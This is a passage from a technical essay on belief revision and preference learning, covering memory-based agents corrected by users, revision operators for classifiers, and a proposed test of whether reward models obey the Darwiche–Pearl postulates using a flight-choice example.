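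|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory, asks questions first | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Memory, learns from corrections afterwards | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Memory, does both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse after the change than an agent without any memory. Once it had a note about a preference, it found no ambiguity and stopped asking. A memory that nobody can correct can therefore be worse than none. Corrections after mistakes solved most of this problem, and adding questions to them made no clear difference in these tasks after the change.

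Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent needs at most one mistake per change of preference if it updates after the first error. The proof assumes this one update fixes everything relevant. The simulated users had many context-dependent preferences, so one correction revealed only part of what had changed, and the best agent still failed nearly a third of the household tasks in the second test.

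Rewriting notes is a kind of revision operator. In one illustration, Kate asks for a Coke. She later says that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and later still that she has come to prefer coffee. The agent has to restrict its first note and replace its second. It relies on a language model to tell the difference from her wording, which carries information about scope that a formula leaves out.

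Replacing a note comes close to satisfying success, but it may delete what the old note said. If Kate's preference for coffee turns out to have been a phase, the memory may no longer mention tea, whereas a list of corrections would. Similarity between notes is also an unreliable guide to whether they conflict. The traveller's three corrections could easily end up as three separate notes, "within budget", "direct" and "not the cheap direct one", and nothing in the memory would mark them as jointly inconsistent. The tests included only one change per user, so they don't measure how well such a memory works after many changes.

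### Learners built from revision operators

Other researchers have designed learners around belief revision. In 2021, Coste-Marquis and Marquis considered how to make a trained classifier comply with background knowledge. They found the usual change operations unsuited to the task and proposed a new one, rectification.

Schwind, Inoue and Marquis explain in *Editing Boolean Classifiers* why a classifier needs different postulates. Suppose a classifier accepts only bd, the cheap direct flight, and the traveller says that b̄d, the expensive direct one, is acceptable too. The classifier can accept both, but an AGM operator would have to give up bd because it would treat b̄d as a claim about which flight is the right one.

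The postulates for adding accepted examples keep a version of the success postulate from belief revision, so the edited classifier must accept every new example. If the original classifier already accepts them all, the edit changes nothing. The way the examples are worded doesn't affect the result. If the edited classifier also accepts some further examples, including them in the edit would have given the same result.

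Like the AGM postulates, these allow extreme behaviour. In the flight example, three permissible operators give the following results.

| Operator | Accepted at first | After approving b̄d | After then approving bd̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | bd | bd, b̄d | bd, b̄d, bd̄ |
| Trivial | bd | all four | all four |
| Drastic | bd | b̄d | bd̄ |

The drastic operator discards the first approval when it receives the second, although the two do not conflict. A stronger condition would require a series of edits to give the same result as one edit with all the examples. Schwind and colleagues consider this too demanding because some standard learners violate it, including the perceptron, an early kind of neural network. They also assume that an expert supplies the examples without error.

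Two years later, in *Iterated Belief Change as Learning*, Schwind, Inoue and colleagues dropped both the success requirement and the assumption that examples are error-free. They built a classifier from an improvement operator. The learner gives every flight a rank, where lower is better. When the traveller accepts a flight, the learner adds to each flight's rank the number of attributes on which it differs from the accepted one. When she rejects a flight, the learner adds the number of attributes each flight shares with the rejected one. It then subtracts the same number from every rank so that the best flight is at 0, and chooses a cut-off that best separates the accepted examples from the rejected ones.

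The order of the examples makes no difference to the result. Accepting and rejecting the same flight also cancel out, because together they raise every rank by the same amount. But the learner extrapolates strongly. If all flights start at 0 and the traveller rejects bd, the ranking becomes

b̄d̄ > {bd̄, b̄d} > bd

so an expensive flight with a stop comes first, although she has never asked for one. Read as a revision by ¬(b∧d), this violates DP1, because three tied flights that all satisfy the correction no longer tie. The learner is also additive, so like a reward model with one weight per attribute, it cannot represent a traveller who wants exactly one of the two.

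Schwind and colleagues compared the learner with eight standard methods on 58 public datasets. On average it performed about as well as Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, and slightly better than the others on recall, the share of positive cases a classifier finds. It was less accurate than more advanced methods such as neural networks. In plots for four datasets, the learned ranks separated positive from negative cases well for mushrooms, phishing websites and rice, but not for whether people in cars would accept a coupon. The coupon dataset was the only one of the four about people's choices.

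Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny (2026) prove in *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change* that a class of improvement operators converges to the truth if the stream contains enough correct reports. This condition is more realistic for a person who keeps making occasional mistakes than the one for lexicographic revision, which required someone to reverse every error.

### A test of the postulates on reward models

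None of these experiments checked whether a reward model obeys the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. The flight example suggests a direct test:

1. Write many descriptions of each of the four kinds of flight, with airlines, times and wording chosen at random.
2. Train a reward model on b, using pairs of flights that differ only in price, with the cheaper one preferred.
3. Continue training on d, using pairs that differ only in whether the flight is direct, and then on ¬(b∧d), using pairs in which bd loses to each of the other three.
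4. After each stage, score new descriptions and compare the average scores of the four kinds.

If the model has learned b, it should rank the flights {bd, bd̄} above {b̄d, b̄d̄} after the first stage. The postulates then require the following.

| Property | When d arrives | When ¬(b∧d) arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Success | a direct flight ranks first | bd no longer ranks first |
| DP1 | bd stays above b̄d | bd̄, b̄d and b̄d̄ keep their order |
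| DP2 | bd̄ stays above b̄d̄ | no pair to check |
| DP3 | bd stays above b̄d̄ | no pair to check if bd was first |
| DP4 | bd doesn't fall below bd̄, nor b̄d below b̄d̄ | no pair to check if bd was first |
| Independence | bd rises above bd̄, and b̄d above b̄d̄ | no pair to check if bd was first |

Each comparison for a correction is between a flight that satisfies it and one that violates it. Any change in the order of two flights that both satisfy it, or both violate it, therefore comes from how the model generalises. After the second stage, the order of bd̄ and b̄d also indicates which operator the model resembles, since lexicographic revision puts b̄d first, while natural and restrained revision put bd̄ first.

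For an additive reward model, one can predict a failure without running the test. Suppose that after two stages the model gives positive weight to both b and d. To satisfy success in the third stage, it must rank some other flight above bd, so at least one of the weights must become negative. If the weight of d is negative, b̄d̄ ranks above b̄d. If the weight of b is negative, b̄d̄ ranks above bd̄. Either result reverses an earlier preference between two flights that satisfy ¬(b∧d), so the model violates DP1 regardless of its training data.

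A model with a third weight, for the combination of b and d, can satisfy both success and DP1, but the outcome may depend on how long it trains. Suppose b and d start with weights of 1 and the combination with 0. At each step, the model trains on all three comparisons with a step size of 0.1. By hand calculation, bd loses first place at the third step, with these scores:

| bd̄ | b̄d | bd | b̄d̄ |
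|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0 |

This ordering satisfies success and DP1. If training continues, the weights of b and d keep falling, and at the twelfth step the expensive flight with a stop overtakes both flights that have one of the two attributes. The test should therefore record the scores throughout training, not just at the end.

The test also needs controls. Two copies of a model trained with different random seeds will disagree slightly, so experimenters should treat scores as tied if they differ by no more than this variation. They could also train another copy on comparisons of hotel rooms to measure how much the flight scores drift when the corrections are unrelated to flights. Pretrained models may associate direct flights with high prices, so a second version of the test should use invented attributes without such associations.

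A simple test of DP2 starts with two copies of the model that has learned b. One trains on d and then on ¬d, while the other trains only on ¬d. Both should rank the same flights first. If the first copy still favours direct flights, the traveller's earlier request still affects the ranking even though she explicitly reversed it.

To test a language model that is corrected in conversation, experimenters can send the corrections as messages and replace the scores with choices between two flights. They should ask for each choice in a separate copy of the conversation, because otherwise each question and answer would become part of the history. They could then send "direct", "with a stop" and "direct" again. An assistant that follows lexicographic revision would return to the ordering it had after the first message, including its preference for cheaper flights within each group.
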